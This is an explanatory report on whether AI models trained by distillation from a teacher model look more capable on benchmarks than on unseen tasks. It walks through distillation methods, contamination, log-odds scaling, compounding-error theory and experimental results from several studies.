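# Whether Distilled AI Models Look More Capable on Evaluations Than They Are

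## What distillation is, and what it means for a score to mislead

Distillation is a way of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to save money, since a large model is slow and expensive to run and a small one can often take over much of its work. A company can also use it to catch up with a competitor that sells access to a stronger model. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong, counts distillation as authorized if it happens inside one company or under a permissive open licence. It uses the term "adversarial distillation" for copying a model through covert access, often against the teacher's terms of use.

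Customers, researchers and governments judge language models largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A student that scores close to its teacher on these tests looks like a near substitute. Whether it is one depends on how well the scores predict performance on tasks outside the tests.

### Four ways of learning from a teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A trained classifier gives a probability to every possible label, including the wrong ones. For a picture of a BMW, it may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The ratios between these probabilities contain information about which things resemble each other, which the label "BMW" alone does not. Hinton and his colleagues therefore trained a small network to match all of a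 large network's probabilities. If z_i is the large network's raw score for label i, the probability of that label is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all labels j. The temperature T is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, so the small ones become big enough to learn from.

In one distillation experiment, a large network (the teacher) made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits, and a smaller one (the student) made 146 when trained alone. The student made only 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected its bias against the missing label, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. Students can evidently generalise beyond their own training examples, and anyone who argues that copying yields only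 shallow skill has to account for that result. But this student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which outsiders rarely get.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the training loss at one position as −Σ q(a) log π(a), where q(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token a, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. This loss equals the teacher's entropy, which training the student cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures their mismatch and is zero only when they agree. Lowering the loss therefore pulls the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training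 language models, Nathan Lambert adds that, in practice, both models must split text into the same tokens. This is part of why the technique does well within one laboratory's family of models.

An outsider usually has only the teacher's text, so they use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to predict example answers token by token. Lambert derives SFT as a crude form of the same idea. Ideally the student would match the teacher's distribution over all possible answers, but there are far too many to sum over, so SFT uses a single answer from the teacher instead. At each position, the student sees the token the teacher wrote but gets no information about which other tokens were likely. People generally mean this kind of training when they talk about one company distilling another's model.

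SFT on reasoning traces works the same way with much longer text. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the student learns to reproduce both the reasoning and the answer. By Lambert's figures, the early data set Stanford Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or about 200 per prompt. OpenThoughts 3 (2025), built for reasoning, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt.

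*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of such students. The Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned open models of 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on 800,000 samples generated with its reasoning model R1. It used only SFT, without reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on its own attempts. The smallest student scored 28.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But it scored lower than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (33.8% against 49.9%), and on the coding test LiveCodeBench (16.9% against 32.9%). Someone who saw only the mathematics results would have badly overestimated the student's ability in science and coding.

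All SFT has the same weakness, which is that the student trains on text the teacher wrote but later has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice seldom reaches. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. In one of the company's examples, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and ignores the fact that they melt. The tokens that start this mistaken reasoning are heavily penalised, but the wrong final answer is not, because it follows predictably from the text before it.

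Distillation can produce large gains. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen team, whose model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after SFT. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800. The teacher need not be another developer's model. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes developers who train a set of specialist teachers, in areas such as mathematics or coding, and then distil them all into one general student. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten such teachers.

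### Research students and imitator models

Researchers' student models are mostly small, and the researchers publish how they trained them. The teacher, the training examples and the base model (the pretrained model from which the student starts) are all known, so anyone can train a second model without the teacher and compare it with the student. DeepSeek's R1 students are examples.

Imitator models are large released systems whose makers are accused of training them partly on a rival's outputs. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of this in February 2026. The training methods are mostly secret. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* noted after the first disclosures that the public record did not yet show how much any one laboratory's models depended on distillation. US security agencies have since called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese developers' strategy, according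 to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Even where copying did take place, it was one of many training steps. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that distillation is used mainly in SFT and the stage just before it, with data sets of about a million prompts. A long process of generating and filtering more data follows, and then extensive reinforcement learning. This later training might repair a weakness found in a small student model trained by SFT alone, or the weakness might persist. Results from student models trained for research are therefore evidence about how distillation can cause a weakness, but it takes further argument to apply them to an imitator model.

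### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum to federal agencies, NSTM-4, on the distillation of American models by foreign entities. Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* quotes the office as writing that models built through unauthorized campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". But the office added that such campaigns let foreign developers release, at far lower cost, products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". MeriTalk reports that the office also called legitimate distillation a vital part of the AI ecosystem.

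Neither sentence gives a figure or names a benchmark. The first is also in slight tension with the Frontier Model Forum's general description of distillation, which mentions transfer with "minimal performance loss". "Select benchmarks" could mean subjects in which the copy happens to be strong, as DeepSeek's smallest student was in mathematics, or it could mean famous tests, as opposed to fresh ones on the same subjects. The second meaning is more worrying, because adding more famous tests would not expose the problem.

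Headline benchmarks are the well-known public tests whose results developers report when they release a model. Their questions, and often their answers, are on the internet and can enter training data. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close equivalents, in that data. Exact copies are fairly easy to filter out, but reworded ones are not. Guo and colleagues concede that variants of test questions may have stayed in their model's training data despite rigorous efforts to remove them.

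A held-out test avoids this by using questions that were not available to the developer during training. One way to get such questions is to use an exam published after the model was trained. Guo and colleagues did this with R1 on the 2025 AIME, where it averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15 and OpenAI's o1 averaged 12.0. On the 2024 exam, the two had scored about the same, with R1 at 79.8% and o1 at 79.2%. The 2025 difference is less than one question, which is too small to support a conclusion, and new exams are often this short.

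The other way is to keep questions secret. *GIM* (2026) uses 615 public questions and 205 private ones, and flags any model whose estimated ability on the two sets differs by more than twice the standard error. Some tests are only semi-private. The evaluator doesn't publish the questions but sends them to models running on the developers' servers, where a developer could in principle record them.

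Score inflation is the amount by which a headline score overstates performance on comparable unseen tasks. A mathematics score that doesn't predict skill at poetry is not inflated, because poetry is not a comparable task.

### Three versions of the claim

The suspicion about distilled models combines three claims that need different evidence. The shortfall claim is that the student is weaker than its teacher. The widening claim is that the student trails its teacher by more on unseen tasks than on headline benchmarks. The matched-score claim is that the student does worse on unseen tasks than an undistilled model with the same headline score.

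An invented example has all three at once. The log-odds columns restate the percentages on a scale explained below.

| Model | Headline benchmark | Unseen test | Headline, log-odds | Unseen, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95% | 80% | 2.94 | 1.39 |
| Student | 90% | 60% | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| Undistilled model | 90% | 70% | 2.20 | 0.85 |

The student scores below its teacher on both tests, so the shortfall claim holds. The gap grows from 5 percentage points on the headline benchmark to 20 on the unseen test, which looks like widening. The student also scores 10 points lower there than an undistilled model that matched it on the headline benchmark.

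Now suppose that the undistilled model had also scored 60% on the unseen test. The teacher's and student's scores would be the same as before, and comparing only those two would still show a large and growing gap. But distillation would not be the cause, because any model at 90% on the headline test would fall just as far. The fall might come from the student's smaller size, or from developers' common habit of tuning models to well-known tests. Only the matched-score claim separates distillation from these explanations. The memorandum's two sentences make the shortfall claim and hint at widening, but do not make the matched-score claim.

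### Why percentage gaps mislead near the ceiling

Part of the widening in the table is an artifact of the percentage scale. A teacher at 95% can gain at most 5 more points, and scores bunch together near the top of a test even when models differ greatly in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of capability, steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%.

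Converting scores to log-odds straightens the curve. The log-odds of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.20 and 99% becomes 4.60. If the S-curve is logistic, the log-odds equal α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and the slope α depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Equal steps in capability then produce equal steps in log-odds on any one test.

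Whether the gap between R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student is larger in mathematics or in science depends on how it is measured. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, R1 scored 97.3% and the student 94.3%, a gap of 3.0 points. On GPQA Diamond, which tests science, they scored 71.5% and 62.1%, a gap of 9.4 points. In log-odds, the gap is larger on MATH-500, at 0.78 compared with 0.43 on GPQA Diamond. The student made more than twice as many errors as R1 in mathematics, but only about a third more in science.

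GPQA is multiple choice with four options, so guessing raises low scores, and correcting for that increases its gap to about 0.51. The MATH-500 figure is based on only roughly 14 wrong answers by the teacher and 28 by the student. If each question is treated as an independent trial, the figure's standard error is about 0.3, so the reversed order is far from certain. Log-odds remove the distortion at the ceiling, but they cannot recover the information lost when a score is almost perfect. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) addresses this by discarding every question that the three strongest reference models all answer correctly and estimating capability from the rest.

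In the invented example, the student's deficit grows from 0.75 to 0.98 in log-odds. Had it stayed at 0.75, the student would still have scored about 65% on the unseen test, some 15 points behind its teacher, so most of the apparent widening comes from the percentage scale. The rest may not reflect a wider gap in capability either, because α differs between benchmarks. If the unseen test had a slope 1.3 times as steep, an unchanged difference in capability would produce the same figures. The matched-score comparison largely avoids this problem because it compares two models on the same test and needs no conversion between tests.

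### Finding a fair comparison model

Researchers in image recognition have had a measure of this kind since 2020, when *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness. To calculate it, researchers plot many ordinary models' scores on a familiar test against their scores on a shifted one and fit a line. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) gives the formula ρ = acc_out − β(acc_in), where acc_out is a model's actual score on the shifted test and β(acc_in) is the score the line predicts from its familiar-test score. Researchers fit the line to the log-odds of the scores. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that this describes the models better than raw percentages do, raising the share of variance explained from 0.98 to 1.0 on two pairs of image tests.

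If undistilled models that score 90% on the headline benchmark typically score 70% on the unseen test, the invented student, at 60%, has an effective robustness of −10 points. Calculating this doesn't require an undistilled model that matches the student exactly, only enough undistilled models to fit the line relating the two scores. The measure is less reliable when the models were trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses this problem. For example, a student trained on mathematics traces might match a more broadly trained model on one mathematics benchmark but score lower on unseen coding problems. The student's narrow training data would be enough to explain that gap, regardless of who or what wrote the traces.

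Real comparison models tend to match the distilled model in some respects but not others. Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning, without R1's outputs, and compared it with the distilled student of the same size. The reinforcement-learning model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and the student scored 72.6%. The student also led on MATH-500, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. These results are good evidence that distillation helped, but they cannot settle the matched-score claim because the headline scores are so far apart.

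"Undistilled" is a matter of degree. Guo and colleagues say that they did not deliberately add synthetic data when training R1's base model, but they found that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. For a cleaner case, they used Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before o1, the first reasoning model, and so could not have picked up reasoning traces from the web. Base models trained on later web text may have learned from such traces. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 exam.

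## Theory: why copying could raise scores more than ability

Distillation itself could make a student score well on headline benchmarks but badly elsewhere, for two reasons. The student gets the teacher's guidance only on the prompts its developer sent, and under SFT it practises continuing the teacher's work but never its own. A serious counterargument is that neither problem matters much, because reasoning traces teach methods that a capable model can apply widely.

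### Coverage

Training lowers the student's average mismatch with the teacher on prompts the developer chose. Two students can match the teacher equally well on this average and still behave quite differently on other prompts, depending on their base models and how they generalise. A developer who cares about headline benchmarks has a reason to send the teacher competition mathematics, short coding puzzles and multiple-choice science, and the student will probably improve most on problems like these. This can happen without any test questions in the training data, although a teacher that has memorised test questions could pass those on too.

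Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, tested how well students copy teachers when size is no obstacle. They measured fidelity, meaning how closely a student matches its teacher's predictions, separately from accuracy on unseen data. In an easy case, they used several hundred thousand teacher-labelled images to copy a small digit-recognition network into another of the same design, and the two agreed on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a student of the same design as its teacher agreed with it on fewer than 80% of test photographs, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images. When the teacher was an average of five networks, the best recipe reached 86% agreement.

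More varied training images helped, as the coverage argument predicts, but only slightly. The bigger problem was that training failed to find the right weights. Under the heaviest image alterations, a student agreed with its teacher on only about 60% of the images it was training on. In another experiment, the researchers started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. The student settled on a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up 25% of the blend, but reached nearly complete agreement with the teacher when they made up 37.5%.

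So a good score does not show that a student is a faithful copy, but missing prompts were not the main reason for poor copying in these experiments. The experiments are weaker evidence about new kinds of prompts, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones. Language-model students also start from a pretrained base model rather than random weights, which may make the teacher's behaviour easier to find. A poor copy is not always a worse model, since some of the identical students were more accurate than their teachers, which requires imperfect copying.

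A teacher can also be too large for a small student to copy well. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) reports that small image classifiers matched their teachers least closely when the teachers were largest, and that these classifiers were less accurate than ones trained by smaller teachers.

In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled language models into students of 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, distillation improved the smallest Qwen student by 10.4% in mathematics and the largest by only 0.2%. Students that agreed more often with their teachers did not do better. The correlation was too weak to distinguish from zero on four of six mathematics tests and negative on the other two. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the correlation between a student's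 performance and how far the wording of its reasoning overlapped with the teacher's was 0.01. The students evidently gained accuracy without adopting the teacher's way of reasoning. Their own reasoning may still have been sound, but checking that would require testing them on unfamiliar problems.

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*. They used reinforcement learning to train specialist teachers in database queries, simulated household chores and online shopping, and then distilled all three into one student. A 1.7-billion-parameter student, trained by SFT on the outputs of 8-billion-parameter teachers, recovered 99.3% of the teachers' improvement over the student's base model. However, its average score in other subjects, such as mathematics and science, fell 14.8 points below the base model's. When the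 teachers were the same size as the student, that average fell by 5.4 points.

The same experiments include something close to a matched-score comparison. Xie and colleagues also trained models without a teacher, by reinforcement learning on all the target tasks at once. Four base models and two sets of tasks give eight comparisons. The models trained without a teacher and the SFT students all recovered at least 92% of the specialists' improvement. Outside the target subjects, the SFT students lost 3.6 points on average, compared with 1.1 for the models without a teacher, and they lost more in seven of the eight comparisons.

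This is good evidence that SFT on a teacher's outputs can produce a narrower model than reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Coverage alone could explain little improvement on other subjects, but not a loss of existing skill. The result is not evidence of score inflation, because science questions are not comparable to online shopping.

### Why long tasks widen every gap

Suppose a task has T steps and a model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^T. The table compares a model with p = 0.99 to one with p = 0.98.

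| Steps | 99% per step | 98% per step | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 81.7% | 8.7 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 13.3% | 23.3 | 1.33 |

The two models look almost the same on single steps, but over 100 steps the better one succeeds nearly three times as often. The gap also grows in log-odds, so the percentage scale doesn't fully explain it. The better model's success rate falls to one half after about 69 steps, and the other's after about 34. This number of steps is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so a model that makes twice as many errors per step can handle tasks about half as long.

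By this calculation, any slightly weaker model will trail by more on long tasks than on short ones, whether or not it was distilled. A student that nearly matches its teacher on short questions but falls far behind on long projects may therefore just be a little worse at every step. Showing that copying did further harm would require comparing the student with a non-distilled model that scores the same on short questions.

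Real tasks are easier than the calculation assumes, because models can notice and fix their mistakes. Differences in this skill also matter more as tasks get longer, and copying might harm the skill itself.

### Compounding error

Once a student trained by SFT makes a mistake, its error rate may rise, because it now has to continue from text unlike its training data. Further mistakes can then make the text even less familiar. Researchers call this exposure bias.

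In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much worse than an expert a student program can perform when it learns by imitating that expert, for example at driving in a video game. Suppose that each of T steps carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and that the student departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. The student's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by up to T²ε, because the student has T chances to make a mistake, each with probability ε, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps.

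The exact figure for a student that never recovers is somewhat lower. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains, the first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and the student then loses the remaining T−t+1 steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected loss is 0.055 steps on a 10-step task and 4.9 steps on a 100-step task, so making the task 10 times as long makes the loss about 89 times as large.

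The remedy is to let the student make its own mistakes during training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a method called DAgger. The student first learns from the expert's demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. The expert marks what it would have done in each situation the student reached. The student then trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats.

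If ε is now the student's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. A driver who drifts toward the kerb can steer back, so u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. The two values of ε also differ, and a student may find it much harder to reach a low error rate on its own messy attempts than on the expert's tidy ones.

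The quadratic bound mostly does not apply to success rates on AI benchmarks, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. It adds up penalties at every step, whereas most benchmarks mark a task once, as passed or failed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) covers both cases by stating the older bound as RTε, where R is the range of the total score. If a task is worth one point, R is 1 and the bound is Tε, which is linear in T even under plain copying.

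Foster and colleagues then proved a bound more favourable to copying for training with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, the student's expected shortfall is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most 8R·ln(2|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of complete demonstrations and |Π| is the number of different policies the student could represent. The length T does not appear in this bound. If the expert chooses partly at random, as language models usually do, the shortfall shrinks more slowly as n grows, but on pass-or-fail tasks it still does not depend on length.

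This result assumes that the student can represent the teacher exactly and uses the same weights at every step. Language models meet the second condition. The result also assumes that the demonstrations are as long as the test tasks, so it gives no guarantee for a student trained on one-page answers and tested on a week's work. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow as tasks got longer. It did grow when the task was to close a string of open brackets in the right order, because longer strings needed a more complex network.

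A small student usually cannot represent a large teacher exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that errors can then grow with output length again, even if some setting of the student's weights comes close to the teacher. They give distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example. They also prove that, in the worst case, no loss that sums token-by-token losses avoids this growth, including those used in interactive training. Compounding error should therefore be worst in small students of much larger teachers. An imitator model may be nearly as large as the model it copies, in which case the theory gives less reason to expect the problem.

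### On-policy distillation in detail

On-policy distillation applies the idea behind DAgger to language models. The student attempts the task, and if that involves tools or a website, its own actions run and it sees the results. The teacher then gives its next-token probabilities at every position in the student's text, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The updated student makes new attempts, so the teacher's corrections address the student's current mistakes.

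The training loss is normally the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) log(π(a)/q(a)), where π is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. It weights each token by the student's probability, whereas the ordinary, forward divergence uses the teacher's. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to start a proof by method A or method B, and the student picks B only 1% of the time. The forward divergence is 1.61 and the reverse is 0.64. If the student picks B only 0.01% of the time, the forward divergence rises to 3.91, but the reverse rises only to 0.69, which is its limit in this example. As *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains, the reverse form strongly penalises text that the teacher finds improbable but puts little direct pressure on the student to learn things it never tries.

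Developers mostly use it to combine their own models. Lambert and Timbers trace the version with several teachers to MiMo Flash V2, released in January 2026, which had about six specialists. They say it spread partly because mathematics, coding and tool use are hard to train in a single run of reinforcement learning, where improving one eventually makes another worse. Xie and colleagues list Kimi K3 among the models that use it. Microsoft instead combined the specialists for MAI-Thinking-1 by SFT on their traces, then did more reinforcement learning.

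An outsider generally cannot use on-policy distillation on a rival's model, because the method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. An imitator could still train its model on the rival's answers by SFT and later run on-policy distillation from its own specialist models. The second step would give the imitator's model practice in recovering from its own mistakes, with corrections from the specialists instead of the rival's model.

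If compounding error were a large problem in practice, on-policy distillation should clearly beat SFT. Several papers reported that it did, but its lead shrank when Xie and colleagues repeated four of those comparisons. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and, for SFT, kept only the teacher's successful attempts. Across the four comparisons, on-policy distillation's lead fell from 5.5–34.3 points to 0.1–2.8 points. On household chores, for example, SFT's score rose from 28.8% to 75.2%, while on-policy distillation's rose from 63.1% to 78.0%.

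In their main experiments, where teachers and student started from the same model, the two methods recovered about the same share of the teachers' skill. On-policy distillation took 15 to 23 times as much computing time to train. With the larger teachers, it recovered only 73.3% of the skill on the three multi-step tasks, against 99.3% for SFT, but the student's scores in other subjects fell by just 3.3 points instead of 14.8. So the student's own practice protected its other abilities far more than it improved its performance on the multi-step tasks. This fits the coverage argument better than the compounding-error argument.

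Xie and colleagues also prove that SFT can be enough in principle. If L is the forward divergence summed over a whole trace, the teacher's and student's success rates differ by at most √(L/2). This guarantees a difference of no more than 10 percentage points only if L is at most 0.02, which averages 0.00002 per token on a 1,000-token trace. Students often do much better than the bound guarantees, but the bound gives little assurance about very long tasks.

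### The argument that traces teach a procedure

A reasoning trace contains much more than the answer to a particular prompt, which is all the coverage argument accounts for. It may show the teacher splitting a problem into parts, trying a substitution, noticing that the result is negative when it should be positive, and going back. Checking a result against a known constraint is as useful in physics or programming as in algebra. A student that learns when to do this could improve on problems quite unlike those in its training data.

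A capable base model may also need few examples. Its pretraining included a great deal of mathematics and code, so it can probably carry out most of the individual steps already, but it does not routinely combine them over a long answer. The bound from Foster and colleagues gives this some formal support, since the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies the student might follow. If pretraining has already ruled out most of those policies, a few traces could be enough to choose among the rest. But the bound applies only to tasks drawn from the same source as the demonstrations, so it cannot show that the procedure transfers to new subjects.

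Training on full traces also reduces the problem of compounding errors, because teachers make mistakes in their reasoning and correct them, which gives the student many examples of recovery. But these examples cover the teacher's mistakes, and a weaker student will make others that the teacher never would.

The effect of copying depends heavily on the base model. A student of 1.5 billion parameters may copy the phrases used in checking an answer without being able to tell whether the answer is wrong. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters and good pretraining is far more likely to have the underlying skill. The results from Ramesh and colleagues do not settle this, because they limited text to 256 tokens, which is too short for the long traces in question.

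### What each theory predicts

The predictions below compare a distilled model with an undistilled one that has the same headline score.

| Theory | New questions of a familiar type | Unfamiliar subjects or formats | Long tasks | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student is only weaker than its teacher | No difference | No difference | No difference | General improvement |
| Coverage | Little difference | Student does worse | Worse if the work is unfamiliar | More varied prompts |
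| Compounding error | No difference if answers are short | No difference if answers are short | Student falls further behind as length grows | Practice on its own attempts |
| Traces teach a procedure | No difference | No difference, or student does better | Little difference | A stronger base model |

The column on new questions helps separate coverage from contamination. A student trained narrowly on many similar problems should still do well on this year's mathematics exam, while a model that only memorised last year's questions should not. A lower score on a new exam of the same kind is therefore evidence of contamination, and only weak evidence that distillation made the student narrow.

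Long tasks are harder to interpret because most of them are also unfamiliar. One way to isolate compounding error would be to give both models the same half-finished tasks, some clean and some containing a mistake typical of the student. If the student suffers from exposure bias, it should do about as well as the other model on the clean tasks and worse on the rest. Reinforcement learning after distillation would shrink that difference, since it trains the student on its own attempts. The effect should be clearest in a student trained only with SFT, and might not appear at all in one that has had months of further training.

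## Controlled experiments: students tested on tasks outside their training

### Copying ChatGPT's answers

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models came close to ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked this by training their own imitators. They used SFT to train GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Most of this output came from conversations users posted online, which covered a wide range of requests.

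About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall and coding, the imitators scored no higher than their base models, and sometimes lower. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from web searches, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before training and 15% after.

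Training the model to imitate ChatGPT on a single task worked far better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. After training on these, the same model scored 27% on Natural Questions, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. If a developer had published only this score, the model would have appeared to be four points behind ChatGPT.

With more of the general conversation data, the ratings stayed roughly flat and the benchmark scores stayed flat or fell, while a larger base model improved both. The researchers concluded that imitators quickly learn ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did too 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. In one example, an imitator's explanation of a machine-learning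 method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was entirely wrong.

Human preference was the misleading measure in this study, as the benchmarks showed. The study is strong evidence that a modest amount of chat data cannot supply knowledge that the base model lacks. It is weaker evidence about later students, which have much better base models and train on long reasoning instead of short chat answers.

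In an early reply, Microsoft trained a small model, Orca (2023), on GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, on the theory that earlier imitation models had learned style because their training data contained little else. Orca did better than those models on reasoning tests but still trailed GPT-4. Its training data was also larger and covered more kinds of task, so the result does not show that the explanations caused the improvement.

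### Reasoning traces and newer exams

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build training data for reasoning. They used eight benchmarks to choose between recipes and set other benchmarks aside until the end. The reserved tests included the 2025 AIME, the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and the more recent LiveCodeBench problems. The table shows their results for five models, four of which learned from reasoning traces.

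| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Older coding problems | Newer coding problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No reasoning traces | 15.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 36.2% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | SFT on R1's traces | 51.3% | 38.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% | 34.5% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | SFT on QwQ-32B's traces | 69.0% | 53.3% | 42.7% | 64.5% | 51.7% |
| AceReason | DeepSeek's 7B student, then reinforcement learning | 71.0% | 50.7% | 33.3% | 60.5% | 44.3% |
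| Skywork-OR1 | DeepSeek's 7B student, then reinforcement learning | 68.3% | 47.3% | 32.7% | 60.4% | 43.8% |

Every model did worse on the newer tests. Between the older and newer coding problems, the model not trained on reasoning traces fell by 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 0.59 for DeepSeek's student and 0.53 for OpenThinker3. Log-odds are an imperfect way to compare models with such different scores, but there is no sign here that the gains from SFT on traces disappear on new problems.

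OpenThinker3 and AceReason scored within two points of each other on the 2024 AIME, but OpenThinker3 did better on all the newer tests and led by more than nine points on HMMT. Here, reinforcement learning on top of an older student carried over to newer tests no better than SFT alone on better traces. The comparison does not settle the matched-score claim, because AceReason is also built on a distilled model.

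The newer exams are also a cleaner test for DeepSeek's students than for OpenThinker3. DeepSeek released its students in January 2025, before either contest, while OpenThinker3's teacher, QwQ-32B, came out in March, after both. Guha and colleagues removed training examples that closely resembled test questions, but they could not control QwQ-32B's own training data.

Based on Guo and colleagues' scores for R1, DeepSeek's student trailed R1, its teacher, by 28.5 points on the 2024 AIME and by about 37 on the 2025 exam. In log-odds, the gap grew from 1.32 to 1.61. This is only weak support for the claim that the gap widens, because different teams tested the two models and R1's 2025 result covers just 15 questions.

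OpenThinker2-7B, the previous model from Guha and colleagues, is a clearer case of a misleading score. It beat DeepSeek's student by 9.4 points on the 2024 AIME (60.7% against 51.3%) but by only 0.7 points on the 2025 exam (38.7% against 38.0%). Both models learned by SFT on reasoning traces, so copying alone cannot explain why most of the lead disappeared. The team chose its data sources by comparing models trained on each one, which may have favoured sources that happened to suit the 2024 exam.

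Some students learn from very little data. LIMO and s1 each used about 1,000 carefully chosen problems, and *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that distillation on a small number of examples can beat reinforcement learning from the same base model. Guha and colleagues compared students trained on the s1 problems with traces from different teachers. The students taught by Google's Gemini and by R1 both scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 exam, the Gemini student scored 26.7% and the R1 student scored 60.0%. The difference is ten questions at most, but it shows that two students with the same score on one test can differ on a newer one because of the traces alone.

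A stronger teacher does not necessarily produce better training traces. R1 outscored QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, which uses questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. But students trained on QwQ-32B's answers to mathematics questions averaged 71.6% on mathematics tests, while those trained on R1's answers to the same kind of questions averaged 64.8%.

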